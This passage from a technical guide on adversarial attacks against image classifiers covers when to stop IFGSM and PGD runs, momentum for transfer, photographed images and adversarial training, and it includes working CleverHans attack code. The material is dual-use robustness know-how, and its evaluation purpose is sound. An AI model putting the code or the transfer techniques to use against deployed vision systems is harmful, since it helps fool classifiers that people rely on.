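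Li and colleagues' results show how much more visibly an attack may have to change an image to reach a higher confidence. They attacked networks that detect whether someone has processed a photograph, for example with a median filter, which smooths an image. The attacker wants the network to classify a processed picture as untouched. They measured the change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures are more alike. The last column below gives the approximate root-mean-square change per pixel, calculated from their average PSNR, for PGD attacks on one network.

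| Required logit margin | Average PSNR | Change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 dB | 0.11 |
| 12 | 52.0 dB | 0.64 |
| 12.5 | 48.9 dB | 0.92 |
| 13 | 45.4 dB | 1.37 |

At a margin of 13, the change is still small but about thirteen times as large as at the first misclassification. A change of 0.11 grey levels spread evenly over the picture would be lost when the picture is saved. *PGD-Imp* avoids this problem by delaying its test. Between margins of 12 and 13, the change more than doubles, while the confidence rises only from 0.999994 to 0.999998. Li and colleagues accepted the larger change because they wanted images that would also fool other networks.

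A random start removes much of this benefit. In an image with 150,528 values, it brings the largest change close to ε and the average change to about half of ε before the first step. Even in the two-pixel example, the run that started at $a = 0.03$, $b = -0.035$ passes τ = 0.5 with a largest change of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for IFGSM. Starting at the original image is therefore better for an attacker who stops early to keep the change small.

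### Matching images by confidence

Experimenters sometimes want images that a classifier classifies with about equal confidence, for example to compare how people respond to them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, tested whether people can recognize in adversarial images the classes that a network assigns to them. In one experiment they used an iterative gradient-sign attack and stopped when the network's confidence in the target class passed 99%. The 200 participants saw three of these images at a time, along with photographs of a target class, and chose the image they thought contained an object of that class. They did no better than chance overall, and they did not choose correctly significantly more often than chance for any single image.

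Because of the threshold, that result can't be explained by the network itself being unsure about the images. But the attack started from random pixel values rather than photographs, so the images looked like television static. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a slight change to a photograph affects people.

Two studies that tested whether adversarial images influence people controlled the size of the change instead of the confidence. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran a fixed number of steps against a combination of classifiers, then kept only the images that fooled all ten of their models, or at least seven of the ten in another condition. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also used a fixed number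 of iterations and, in most of their experiments, limited the change to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. At the limit of 2, in a task with two choices, people chose in the direction of the attack on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%.

For experiments with people, controlling ε is usually better. People see the pixels and not the network's confidence, and two images with a confidence of 0.99 can differ greatly in how much the attacker changed them. An experimenter could set both ε and τ and discard the images that don't reach τ, but the remaining images would be those that were easiest to attack.

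Stopping at τ also matches confidences only roughly, because the last step usually overshoots. With τ = 0.5, the two-pixel run stops at a confidence of 0.589. The experimenter can get closer to τ by repeatedly halving the interval between the last two images. Both images lie in the ε-ball, so every image on the line segment between them does too. For the two-pixel run, this search ends at $a = b = 0.05$, where the confidence is exactly 0.5.

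### Published thresholds

Published examples of IFGSM or PGD with a target-confidence stop seem to be rare, so there is no standard value of τ. Dujmović and colleagues report their threshold (99%), attack library (Foolbox) and networks (AlexNet and ResNet-18), but not ε, the step size or a cap on the number of steps. ε would mean little in their case because they had no original photograph to stay close to.

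*Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) describes a similar attack for use in training, which runs until the classifier assigns the target class with confidence C. The threshold isn't a fixed number. The trainer keeps a running average of the classifier's confidence on ordinary images of each class and sets C to match. The step size isn't fixed either:

$$\gamma = \frac{|\log C - \log p_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x \log p_y \rVert}$$

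Here $p_y$ is the current confidence in the target class. The numerator is the remaining gap in log-confidence, and the denominator is the rate at which log-confidence changes with distance, so γ is the distance that would close the gap if the relationship were linear. With C = 0.9 and L2 lengths, the step is 0.055 at the original two-pixel image and 0.005 at the point IFGSM reaches after step 5. Steps that shrink near the threshold overshoot it less than fixed steps do.

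Li and colleagues report more of their settings, but their threshold is a logit margin, which converts exactly to a confidence because their classifiers have two classes. They started PGD with ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.005 and 100 iterations, then used a binary search to improve ε and the step size. They also ran IFGSM for 100 steps. They had first tried running the attack until the image reached a set PSNR, but found that a larger change didn't necessarily make the attack stronger.

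Other kinds of attack have confidence thresholds too. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (2023) adds to DeepFool a choice of target class and a minimum confidence.

### One threshold on two models

A confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing on every classifier. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 2 leaves every label unchanged, so exactly the same images fool it, but its confidences become more extreme. Here are the confidences in the two-pixel run for three versions of the classifier that differ only in this scale:

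| Logits | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.545 | 0.641 | 0.727 |
| Original | 0.589 | 0.761 | 0.877 |
| Doubled | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.981 |

With two classes, the attack takes the same steps on all three versions. At τ = 0.9, it succeeds at step 4 on the doubled version and fails on the others. Comparing success rates at τ = 0.9 would make the doubled version look less robust, although all three versions agree on the label of every image.

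A logit margin has the same weakness, since doubling the logits doubles the margin. In Li and colleagues' test on median-filtered images, PGD reached a margin of 12 on one network with an average PSNR of 52.0 dB, and a margin of 50 on another with a similar PSNR of 50.3 dB. Li and colleagues therefore chose a separate range of margins for each network. Only the test for a change of label does not depend on the scale of the logits.

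Temperature scaling reduces the problem by dividing each model's logits by a constant, chosen so that the model's confidences match its accuracy on held-out images. This makes confidences more comparable between models, at least for ordinary pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues calibrated the models for most of their experiments before making their images. Another way to allow for differences between models is to set the threshold from each model's usual confidence, as in the training attack above.

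### An early stop is not the smallest change

Stopping early returns the first image on one path that passes the test, but a different path might have passed with a smaller change. In the two-pixel example, any ε above 0.05 can change the label, but IFGSM stops at 0.06. With a step size of 0.04, it would stop at 0.08. The size of the final change therefore depends partly on the step size and is only an upper bound on the smallest change that works.

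Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change directly. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a loss $f$, and searches for the smallest constant that still gives the target label. To compare different versions of $f$, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the constant for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. For random target classes on MNIST, the average L2 change was 4.35 with the cross-entropy loss and 3.47 with a version based on the logit margin.

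The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, needs less computation. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Approximate the boundary between the true class and each other class by a flat surface, and pick the nearest one.
2. Find the closest point on that surface to the current image, and the closest point to the original image.
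3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, or slightly beyond it.
4. If the new image has a wrong label, record it if it is the closest so far, then move it 10% of the way back towards the original.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the original and the best adversarial image for the point where the label changes. In the two-pixel example, the move back in item 4 takes the image where IFGSM stopped from $a = b = 0.06$ to $a = b = 0.054$, which still has the target label at a confidence of 0.538. A search along the rest of the line would approach the true minimum, $a = b = 0.05$. The minimum doesn't usually lie on this line, but anyone who stops IFGSM early can add such a search, which takes a few forward passes.

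FAB has no step size, and Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change its result. Because FAB estimates the smallest change for each image, a single run gives the robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each ε. But FAB in this form accepts any wrong label and stays close to the class boundary, so it can't produce images with a chosen confidence in a chosen class. An experimenter who wants the smallest change at a given confidence can use Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ above zero, and should check that each image reached the margin.

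## What early stopping changes in the results

An attack that stops early leaves the image closer to the original and the classifier less confident in the wrong label. Stopping early does not change robust accuracy, but it can matter a great deal when the image has to fool a second classifier, still work after being photographed, or serve as training data.

### Robust accuracy

Croce and Hein call an image adversarial if the classifier mislabels it, it lies within ε of the original, and its pixel values are valid. This definition does not depend on the classifier's confidence. Once a run has produced such an image, the classifier has failed on that picture, and further steps cannot change the number of failures.

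AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the pictures that earlier attacks failed to change enough to fool the classifier. In Croce and colleagues' test on 50 pictures, described earlier, the classifier labels 46 correctly before the attack. The first component attack fools it on 19 of them. The second runs only on the remaining 27 and fools it on one more.

Stopping at the first wrong label also prevents later steps from undoing the misclassification, as they did in the two-pixel run with a step size of 0.20.

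Counting only the images that reach a target confidence τ understates how often the attack succeeds. The two-pixel run ends at a confidence of 0.877 and never reaches τ = 0.9, but the classifier mislabels the image from step 3 onwards. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack fools it on 500 of those 900, and only 350 of the 500 reach τ. Robust accuracy is 40%, but a count based on τ would give 55%. An experimenter can still let the runs continue to τ, as long as the program records every image that the classifier mislabels along the way.

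Early stopping changes the average loss or confidence. In the two-pixel run, the loss on the true class is 0.89 at step 3, when the label changes, and 2.10 at step 5. Average losses from early-stopped and full runs are therefore not comparable, even when both give the same robust accuracy.

### Transfer and the logit margin

Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial images with a larger logit margin κ transfer better to another classifier. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. They then attacked one network with margins from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting images on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%.

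They repeated the test with a second network trained by defensive distillation. In this defence, a network learns from the confidences of an earlier network of the same design instead of from plain labels. The softmax divides the logits by a temperature, here 100, during training but not afterwards. The trained network's logits are then roughly 100 times as large, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss often rounds to zero and many attacks fail. The distilled network still misclassified adversarial images made on the ordinary network, though transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. An attacker has to set margins this large on the logits, because the softmax confidence has already rounded to 1.

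The experiment doesn't show that confidence itself causes the transfer. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed ε, and a larger margin generally requires a larger change to the image. That larger change could also help the image fool the second network.

Mądry and colleagues kept ε fixed at 0.3 when they ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss on their robust MNIST network. The table gives the network's accuracy after 40 steps, first under direct attack and then on adversarial images generated using an independently trained copy. Without an attack, its accuracy was 98.8%.

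| Loss used by PGD | Attacked directly | Images made on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 93.9% | 96.4% |

With κ raised to 50, the direct attack fooled the network on only about ten more of the 10,000 test images. This is expected because κ affects the loss only after the label has changed, and by then the image has already fooled the network. The tiny difference may come from the random starting points.

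On images from the copy, the same change in κ produced about 60 more errors, so the attack lowered the network's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.8. A larger margin therefore seems to help transfer at a fixed ε too, but far less than in Carlini and Wagner's test, which used a different perturbation limit and differently trained networks.

### Momentum and the number of steps

IFGSM can fool the network it attacks almost every time and still transfer badly to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues compare this to overfitting in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. FGSM "underfits" because its linear approximation breaks down over a long step. IFGSM follows each new gradient greedily and can end at a local maximum of the loss that exists only in the attacked network.

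Their remedy is to step along a running total of the gradients:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_n, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})$$

The running total of gradients starts at zero. Raw gradients can differ greatly in size, so the attack divides each one by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) to give every step the same weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. At μ = 0 the method is IFGSM, and at μ = 1, the value that worked best for transfer, all past gradients count equally. The step size is ε/N, so the image can't leave the ε-ball. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, but it carries over part of the previous move instead of adding up gradients.

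In the two-pixel example, with μ = 1 and five steps of 0.02, momentum gives a worse result on the classifier under attack. The slope in $b$ turns negative at 0.06, but the running total is still positive, so $b$ continues to 0.10. Now take a second classifier that is harder to fool but has no curved term:

$$m' = -7 + 40a + 40b$$

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | Target confidence, first classifier | Target confidence, second classifier |
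|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM, stopped when the label changes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.589 | 0.100 |
| IFGSM, five steps | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.877 | 0.354 |
| Momentum, five steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Only the momentum image fools both classifiers. IFGSM adjusted $b$ to a curve that the second classifier lacks, and stopping early also left part of the permitted change unused. With a different second classifier, the IFGSM image could do better than the momentum image.

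Dong and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all their test networks labelled correctly. They used ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and ten steps for the iterated attacks. These are the success rates of untargeted images made on Inception v3:

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
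| IFGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to IFGSM roughly doubles its transfer success without reducing its success on the network under attack. FGSM also usually transfers better than IFGSM here, but IFGSM did better in two of the twelve pairings of ordinarily trained networks, both times when the images were tested on Inception v3. Images made with momentum on Inception v3 fooled the three adversarially trained networks in the test only 7.8% to 15.2% of the time.

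Attacking several networks at once raises the success rate further. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of the other three ordinary networks and attacked the average with momentum, 87.9% of the resulting images fooled Inception v3. Images made by attacking only one of the three fooled it 53.6% to 69.8% of the time.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. IFGSM's transfer gradually fell as the number rose, while transfer with momentum stayed high. A short run in this experiment differs from a long run stopped early because the step size is ε/N. A three-step run takes longer steps and can use all of ε, while a ten-step run stopped at step 3 has moved each pixel value by at most 30% of ε. Dong and colleagues found that transfer rose about linearly with ε, so stopping early probably reduces transfer.

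They also suggest that momentum may succeed because steadier steps produce a larger change in the L2 norm. Here too, the size of the change may explain part of the method's apparent effect. Both transfer experiments used networks from 2017 or earlier, and the percentages could be quite different for current networks.

### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues also used their printed and photographed images to measure how often a camera undoes an attack. Each combination of attack and ε had 102 images. They typically lost 3% to 6% of these because their cropping program could not find the codes in the corners of the sheet.

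Their measure is the destruction rate. It covers the images for which the classifier labelled the original correctly and the adversarial version wrongly, and it is the share of these that get the true label back after the transformation. They measured it for randomly chosen pictures and for preselected ones. For the second group they required a confidence of at least 0.8 in the predicted class. The results at ε = 16 were:

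| Attack | Random pictures | Preselected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| IFGSM | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

With preselected images, photographing undid the iterated attacks more often than without preselection, and undid FGSM less often. This was also true at ε = 2, 4 and 8. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments between pixel values, which a photograph destroys.

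That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about confidence alone. For each preselected picture, the classifier also had to label the original correctly and leave the true class out of its top five guesses for the adversarial version. The two groups therefore contain different pictures, and some pictures are easier to disrupt than others.

The classifier correctly labelled only 81.8% of FGSM's unaltered preselected pictures after they were photographed, compared with about 94% of the random group. The 94% figure counts only pictures the classifier had labelled correctly before and assumes that the camera corrected no mistakes. FGSM's preselected pictures thus seem to have been unusually fragile, which could explain why so few of them recovered their true label. The iterated attacks show no such consistent difference, so their higher destruction rates need another explanation.

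The samples are also small. IFGSM's rate of 40.4% comes from roughly 50 images, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the increase, because the rate rose in all eight comparisons for the two iterated attacks. A cleaner test would be to photograph several versions of the same picture that were altered by the same amount but differ in the classifier's confidence.

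The photographs also seem to contradict Carlini and Wagner's result that images with larger margins transfer better. This may be because Carlini and Wagner's attack could gain confidence by changing the image more, while Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attacks had to stay within ε and could gain confidence only by tuning the changes more finely.

Purely digital changes can also undo an attack. In a separate test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and IFGSM images and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, with rates that could reach 80% to 90% for the iterated attacks. Saving adversarial images as JPEG files can therefore undo the attack, so the saved files are worth testing again.

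### Training on early-stopped attacks

In adversarial training the attack supplies the training images, so an early stop changes what the network learns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-length PGD can carry an image far across the class boundary, into a region full of ordinary images of another class. The network then has trouble fitting both. Their alternative, friendly adversarial training, treats each training image as follows:

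1. Run PGD for up to K steps.
2. Once the network mislabels the image, take a fixed number of extra steps, usually between 0 and 3, and stop.
3. If the network never mislabels the image, keep the result of step K.

Zhang and colleagues write the number of extra steps as τ, but it is a count and not a confidence. The extra steps are a rough substitute for a condition on the loss. In the ideal version, the trainer looks for the image $x'$ in the ε-ball with the lowest loss on the true class $y$ that still satisfies

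$$J(x', y) - \min_k J(x', k) \ge \rho$$

With the cross-entropy loss, the left side equals the highest logit minus the true class's logit, so ρ is a logit margin, much like κ. The usual min-max training searches for the highest loss instead.

Stopping early saves backward passes, particularly at the start of training, when the network is easy to fool. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to make it misclassify an image, so the training images become harder without the trainer setting a schedule.

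The number of extra steps controls a trade-off between ordinary accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and robust accuracy. With no extra steps, Zhang and colleagues' networks had the highest ordinary accuracy but lower robust accuracy. One extra step raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Beyond about two steps, robust accuracy stopped improving while ordinary accuracy kept falling.

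The main results are for attacks on wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The lower half of the table covers TRADES, a training method that uses both unmodified and adversarial images and has a parameter for balancing accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
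| Friendly, training ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, training ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES, training ε = 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Friendly TRADES, training ε = 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

At a training ε of 8/255, stopping early adds about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy and leaves robustness almost unchanged. At 16/255, it no longer improves ordinary accuracy but makes the network somewhat more robust, with a smaller gain against attacks that use the Carlini-Wagner loss. Zhang and colleagues took the results for full-length PGD and TRADES from earlier papers, so other differences in training may have contributed.

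"Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger" concludes that robustness need not come at the expense of ordinary accuracy, but its own figures show that friendly training only narrows the accuracy gap. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about six points above the best friendly network in the upper half of the table.

The robustness held up under stronger attacks about as well as TRADES's did. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy of the friendly network trained at ε = 8/255 from 46.1% to 45.3%. On the RobustBench list, which uses AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues' entry has 53.51% robust accuracy and 84.52% ordinary accuracy, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for TRADES. The list doesn't show which variant they submitted, but the ordinary accuracy is closest to that of friendly TRADES at 16/255.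 A similar method that Sitawarin and colleagues developed independently has 86.84% ordinary accuracy but only 50.72% robust accuracy.

### Stopping the attack and stopping the training

In machine learning, "early stopping" more often means ending training before the network overfits, which limits the number of passes through the training set. Friendly training instead limits the number of attack steps on each image. A trainer can use either or both.

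Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed how much stopping training early matters in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from full-length PGD attacks and tested it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy fell on average from 37.3% to 14.5%. Performance on the training images kept improving, so the network was overfitting to the training attacks.

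This makes it harder to attribute a gain to a new training method. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched the published result of TRADES, which also relied on an early checkpoint. Their RobustBench entry has 53.42% robust and 85.34% ordinary accuracy, about the same as the friendly network, although their network is twice as wide. A fair test of friendly training would use the same network and the same rule for choosing the stopping point for both methods. Rice and colleagues picked their best checkpoint using the test images, which makes the peak slightly optimistic. Using separate validation images avoids this.

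### Which rule for which purpose

The following table includes the uses of early stopping described earlier, such as making images of equal confidence.

| Purpose | When to stop the attack | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measure robust accuracy | At the first wrong label | Count a wrong label at any step, whatever its confidence |
| Measure targeted success | When the target class has the highest logit | Report success at a threshold τ separately |
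| Keep the change small | At the first misclassification, starting from the original image | Search back towards the original for a smaller change |
| Match images by confidence | When the target confidence reaches τ | Report how many images never reach τ |
| Fool another classifier | After a fixed N, with momentum; or at a large κ | Test on a network that played no part in the attack |
| Survive printing and a camera | No rule has good evidence behind it | Photograph trial prints made with several attacks |
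| Make training images | Up to three steps after the first misclassification, or after a fixed N | Use validation images to decide when to end the training itself |

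## Running the attacks with CleverHans

CleverHans is a free Python library of attacks on image classifiers and other machine-learning models. Its developers wrote it to make published results comparable. If two laboratories each write their own PGD and report robust accuracies of 60% and 50%, the first may have a more robust model or just a weaker implementation of the attack. Using the same code rules out the second explanation, but the user still chooses the settings, and a run that is too short is weak in any library. High accuracy under the library's attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is robust, although *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* claims that it does.

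The technical report has 26 authors, including Goodfellow (FGSM), Kurakin (IFGSM), Carlini (the logit-margin loss) and Dong (momentum), who were lead authors on papers described earlier. They named the library after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answers from people's behaviour. He couldn't answer without seeing their faces. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the name comes from a talk by Bob Sturm, who used the horse to ask whether machine-learning systems learn what their makers think they learn.

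### Versions and upkeep

The developers opened the CleverHans repository in September 2016. Up to version 3.1.0, the attacks ran on TensorFlow 1. The user created an attack object for a model and called its `generate` method, which built a computation graph for TensorFlow to run later. Version 4.0.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and added full support for PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, according to the release note on GitHub. Its attacks are plain functions that take images and return altered images. Snyk's *cleverhans* page lists the release date of version 4.0.0 as 24 July 2021.

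Development has since almost stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories, the official repository last changed on 10 April 2024. The index's spring 2026 record lists 4.0.0 as the latest release, with 45 open issues and no commits in the past year. The README still describes the library as under continual development, but the setups it lists as tested (Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7, JAX 0.2 and TensorFlow 2.4) are all more than five years old.

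This matters less for PGD than for most software, because the algorithm hasn't changed and the code is short. Users are more likely to have trouble with installation or outdated instructions. In March 2026, the project's documentation page, CleverHans' *attacks module*, still described the TensorFlow 1 classes, so code written from it fails on version 4.

### The parameters of PGD

The main arguments have the same meaning in both versions, though some names differ.

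| Parameter | Meaning | Version 3.1.0 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eps` | Perturbation size ε | 0.3 | Required |
| `eps_iter` | Step size α | 0.05 | Required |
| `nb_iter` | Number of steps N | 10 | Required |
| `norm` (`ord` in 3.1.0) | L∞ or L2 | L∞ | Required |
| `clip_min`, `clip_max` | Lowest and highest valid pixel values | None | None |
| `y` | Class labels | Model's own prediction | Model's own prediction |
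| `targeted` | Whether `y` holds target classes | Separate argument, `y_target` | False |
| `rand_init` | Start at a random point | On | On |
| `sanity_checks` | Check the inputs and settings | On | On |

The 3.1.0 values come from CleverHans' source code. The version 4 column follows IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*, an adapted copy of the PyTorch function. CleverHans' own version 4 example, *cifar10_tutorial.py*, also passes all four required values.

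The old default ε of 0.3 is the usual limit for MNIST, but on colour photographs it would allow a change of 76 grey levels. Ten steps of 0.05 can move a pixel value by 0.5, which is enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball from the original image but not to cross the whole ball from a random start. A user who lowers `eps` to 8/255 but leaves `eps_iter` at its default gets an error, because the step may not be longer than ε. With `eps` at 0.05 the attack runs, but each step is as long as ε. Version 4 avoids these mistakes by making the user choose all the values.

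The clipping bounds are optional, but an attack on images should always have them. Without them, a black pixel can become darker than black, which makes the image invalid. The sanity checks in CleverHans 3.1.0 also compare the input images with the bounds, so they can catch normalized images that the user mistakes for images on the 0-to-1 scale. They also reject an L∞ limit wider than the whole pixel range, such as ε = 8 on that scale. They can't catch the opposite mistake of using ε = 0.031 on images from 0 to 255.

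Version 3.1.0 also has a `clip_grad` option, which ignores the gradient of any pixel value that is already at its bound and would move past it. This does not change the image under L∞, because clipping cancels the move anyway, but under L2 it leaves more of the step for the other pixels.

A separate argument sets the size of the random start, which is ε by default. With this default, IRT SystemX's copy mistakenly sets the lower limit of the random change to +ε instead of −ε, so every "random" start adds exactly ε to every pixel value. All restarts then follow the same path, and twenty runs find no more than one run does. CleverHans does not have this mistake, which is the kind of hidden difference its developers wanted to eliminate.

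### Which label the attack uses

If the user gives no labels, CleverHans attacks the class that the model predicts for the original image. According to CleverHans' documentation, this avoids label leaking, the effect described earlier in which an adversarially trained network uses the pattern of an FGSM change to predict the true label. Using the predicted label changes the attack only on images that the model misclassifies, where an attack computed from the true label could leak that label to the network.

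Under this rule, an untargeted attack moves each image away from the model's prediction, so an image that the model mislabels may end up in its true class. If a model mislabels 290 of 1,000 images and the attack corrects 20 of them, measured robust accuracy is two percentage points too high. The experimenter can avoid this by counting only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Passing the true labels is also reasonable with PGD, since Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with iterated attacks.

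A targeted attack needs `y` as well as `targeted=True`. In IRT SystemX's copy, leaving out `y` makes the model's own prediction the target. The attack then strengthens that prediction, so the model looks almost perfectly robust.

### L1 and the dispute over normalization

PGD in CleverHans works with L∞ and L2 but stops with an error for L1, where ε limits the sum of the absolute changes. Under L1, the one-step attack inside the loop would change only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, because spending the whole budget there raises a linear loss the most. The recommended alternative in the 3.1.0 error message is `SparseL1Descent`, which spreads the change over a number of pixels that the user can control.

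In the CleverHans GitHub issue *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, a user objected that the library's L2 attack did not divide the gradient by its length before each step, as Mądry and colleagues' own code does. Another user replied that this division was a heuristic and that CleverHans followed the strict definition of projected gradient descent. He added that the choice hardly matters under L2, since using a different step size for each image would cancel the difference. However, the gradient's length also changes from step to step, so a step size fixed for each image cannot compensate.

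The objection seems to have been mistaken anyway. The one-step attack uses the helper function `optimize_linear`. According to IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, this function finds the best input to a linear function under a norm limit. For L2, that input is the normalized step derived earlier. Sign steps under L∞ need no normalization.

A CleverHans bug report describes a GPU memory leak in the PyTorch projection function when the norm is 2, which may affect users running L2 attacks.

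### A call for a CIFAR-10 model

The following call runs PGD in PyTorch with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and N = 20, the settings of Mądry and colleagues' hardest CIFAR-10 test:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from cleverhans.torch.attacks.projected_gradient_descent import (
    projected_gradient_descent,
)

model.eval()
x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(
    model, x,
    eps=8/255, eps_iter=2/255, nb_iter=20, norm=np.inf,
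    clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0,
    y=labels,
)
print((x_adv - x).abs().max())   # about 0.0314
```

`x` is a batch of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and `labels` holds their true classes as whole numbers. The model must return logits, so the user should remove any final softmax layer. Otherwise the loss will apply softmax a second time and distort the gradients. `model.eval()` switches off training behaviour such as dropout, which would add randomness to the test.

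For IFGSM, the user sets `rand_init=False`. For a targeted attack, the user passes the target classes as `y` and sets `targeted=True`. The function runs the attack once per call, so to use restarts, the user calls it in a loop and passes the original `x` each time.

CleverHans' own tutorial scales images to the range from −1 to 1 and attacks with ε = 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. For a program that uses the 0-to-1 scale, ε and the step size need to be halved. That makes ε 0.025, or about 6.4/255, which is below the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Copying 0.05 unchanged doubles the perturbation to almost 13/255. The tutorial also leaves out the clipping bounds, so its adversarial images may contain pixel values outside the valid range.

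### A loop that stops at a target confidence

PGD in CleverHans always takes `nb_iter` steps. In version 3.1.0, the loop's only condition is that the step counter is below that number, and IRT SystemX's copy of the newer function uses an ordinary counting loop. Neither checks the classifier's confidence between steps, so a user who wants to stop at a confidence threshold τ has to write their own loop.

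In CleverHans, Carlini and Wagner's attack has an argument called `confidence`, but it sets the logit margin κ, not the softmax confidence. Setting it to 0.9 produces images with a guaranteed softmax confidence of only 0.71 on two classes and 0.21 on ten. The same attack's `abort_early` stops a run that is no longer making progress, whatever the confidence. Version 3.1.0 also has `MaxConfidence`, an attack on systems that reject low-confidence predictions. It looks for a wrong label with the highest possible confidence and doesn't stop at a target confidence.

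The simplest way to write the loop is to use the library's one-step function, with its `eps` set to the step size α, and clip the result around the original image:

```python
from cleverhans.torch.attacks.fast_gradient_method import (
    fast_gradient_method,
)

@torch.no_grad()
def confidence(model, images, target):
    probs = model(images).softmax(dim=1)
    return probs.gather(1, target.unsqueeze(1)).squeeze(1)

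def attack_until(model, x, target, eps, alpha, max_steps, tau):
    x_adv = x.clone()
    conf = confidence(model, x_adv, target)
    stop_step = torch.full_like(target, -1)    # -1: tau not reached
    stop_step[conf >= tau] = 0

    for n in range(1, max_steps + 1):
        idx = torch.where(stop_step < 0)[0]    # images still running
        if len(idx) == 0:
            break
        x0, t = x[idx], target[idx]
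        new = fast_gradient_method(
            model, x_adv[idx], eps=alpha, norm=np.inf,
            clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0, y=t, targeted=True,
        ).detach()
        new = x0 + torch.clamp(new - x0, -eps, eps)   # original image
        new = new.clamp(0.0, 1.0)
        x_adv[idx] = new
        conf[idx] = confidence(model, new, t)
        stop_step[idx[conf[idx] >= tau]] = n

    return x_adv, conf, stop_step
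```

The loop follows the pseudocode given earlier. The variable `x` never changes, so the ε-ball stays where it is. As written, this is IFGSM. For PGD, the user replaces the first line of `attack_until` with one that adds random noise once, before the loop:

```python
    x_adv = (x + torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)).clamp(0, 1)
```

The one-step function doesn't return its logits, so the loop needs another forward pass to measure the confidence. If computing a gradient takes two to three times as long as a forward pass, the extra pass adds a third to a half to the time for each step. A user who also writes the gradient step can reuse its logits and avoid most of that extra time.

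The two-pixel classifier makes a good test, because version 4 accepts any function that turns images into logits:

```python
def two_pixels(x):
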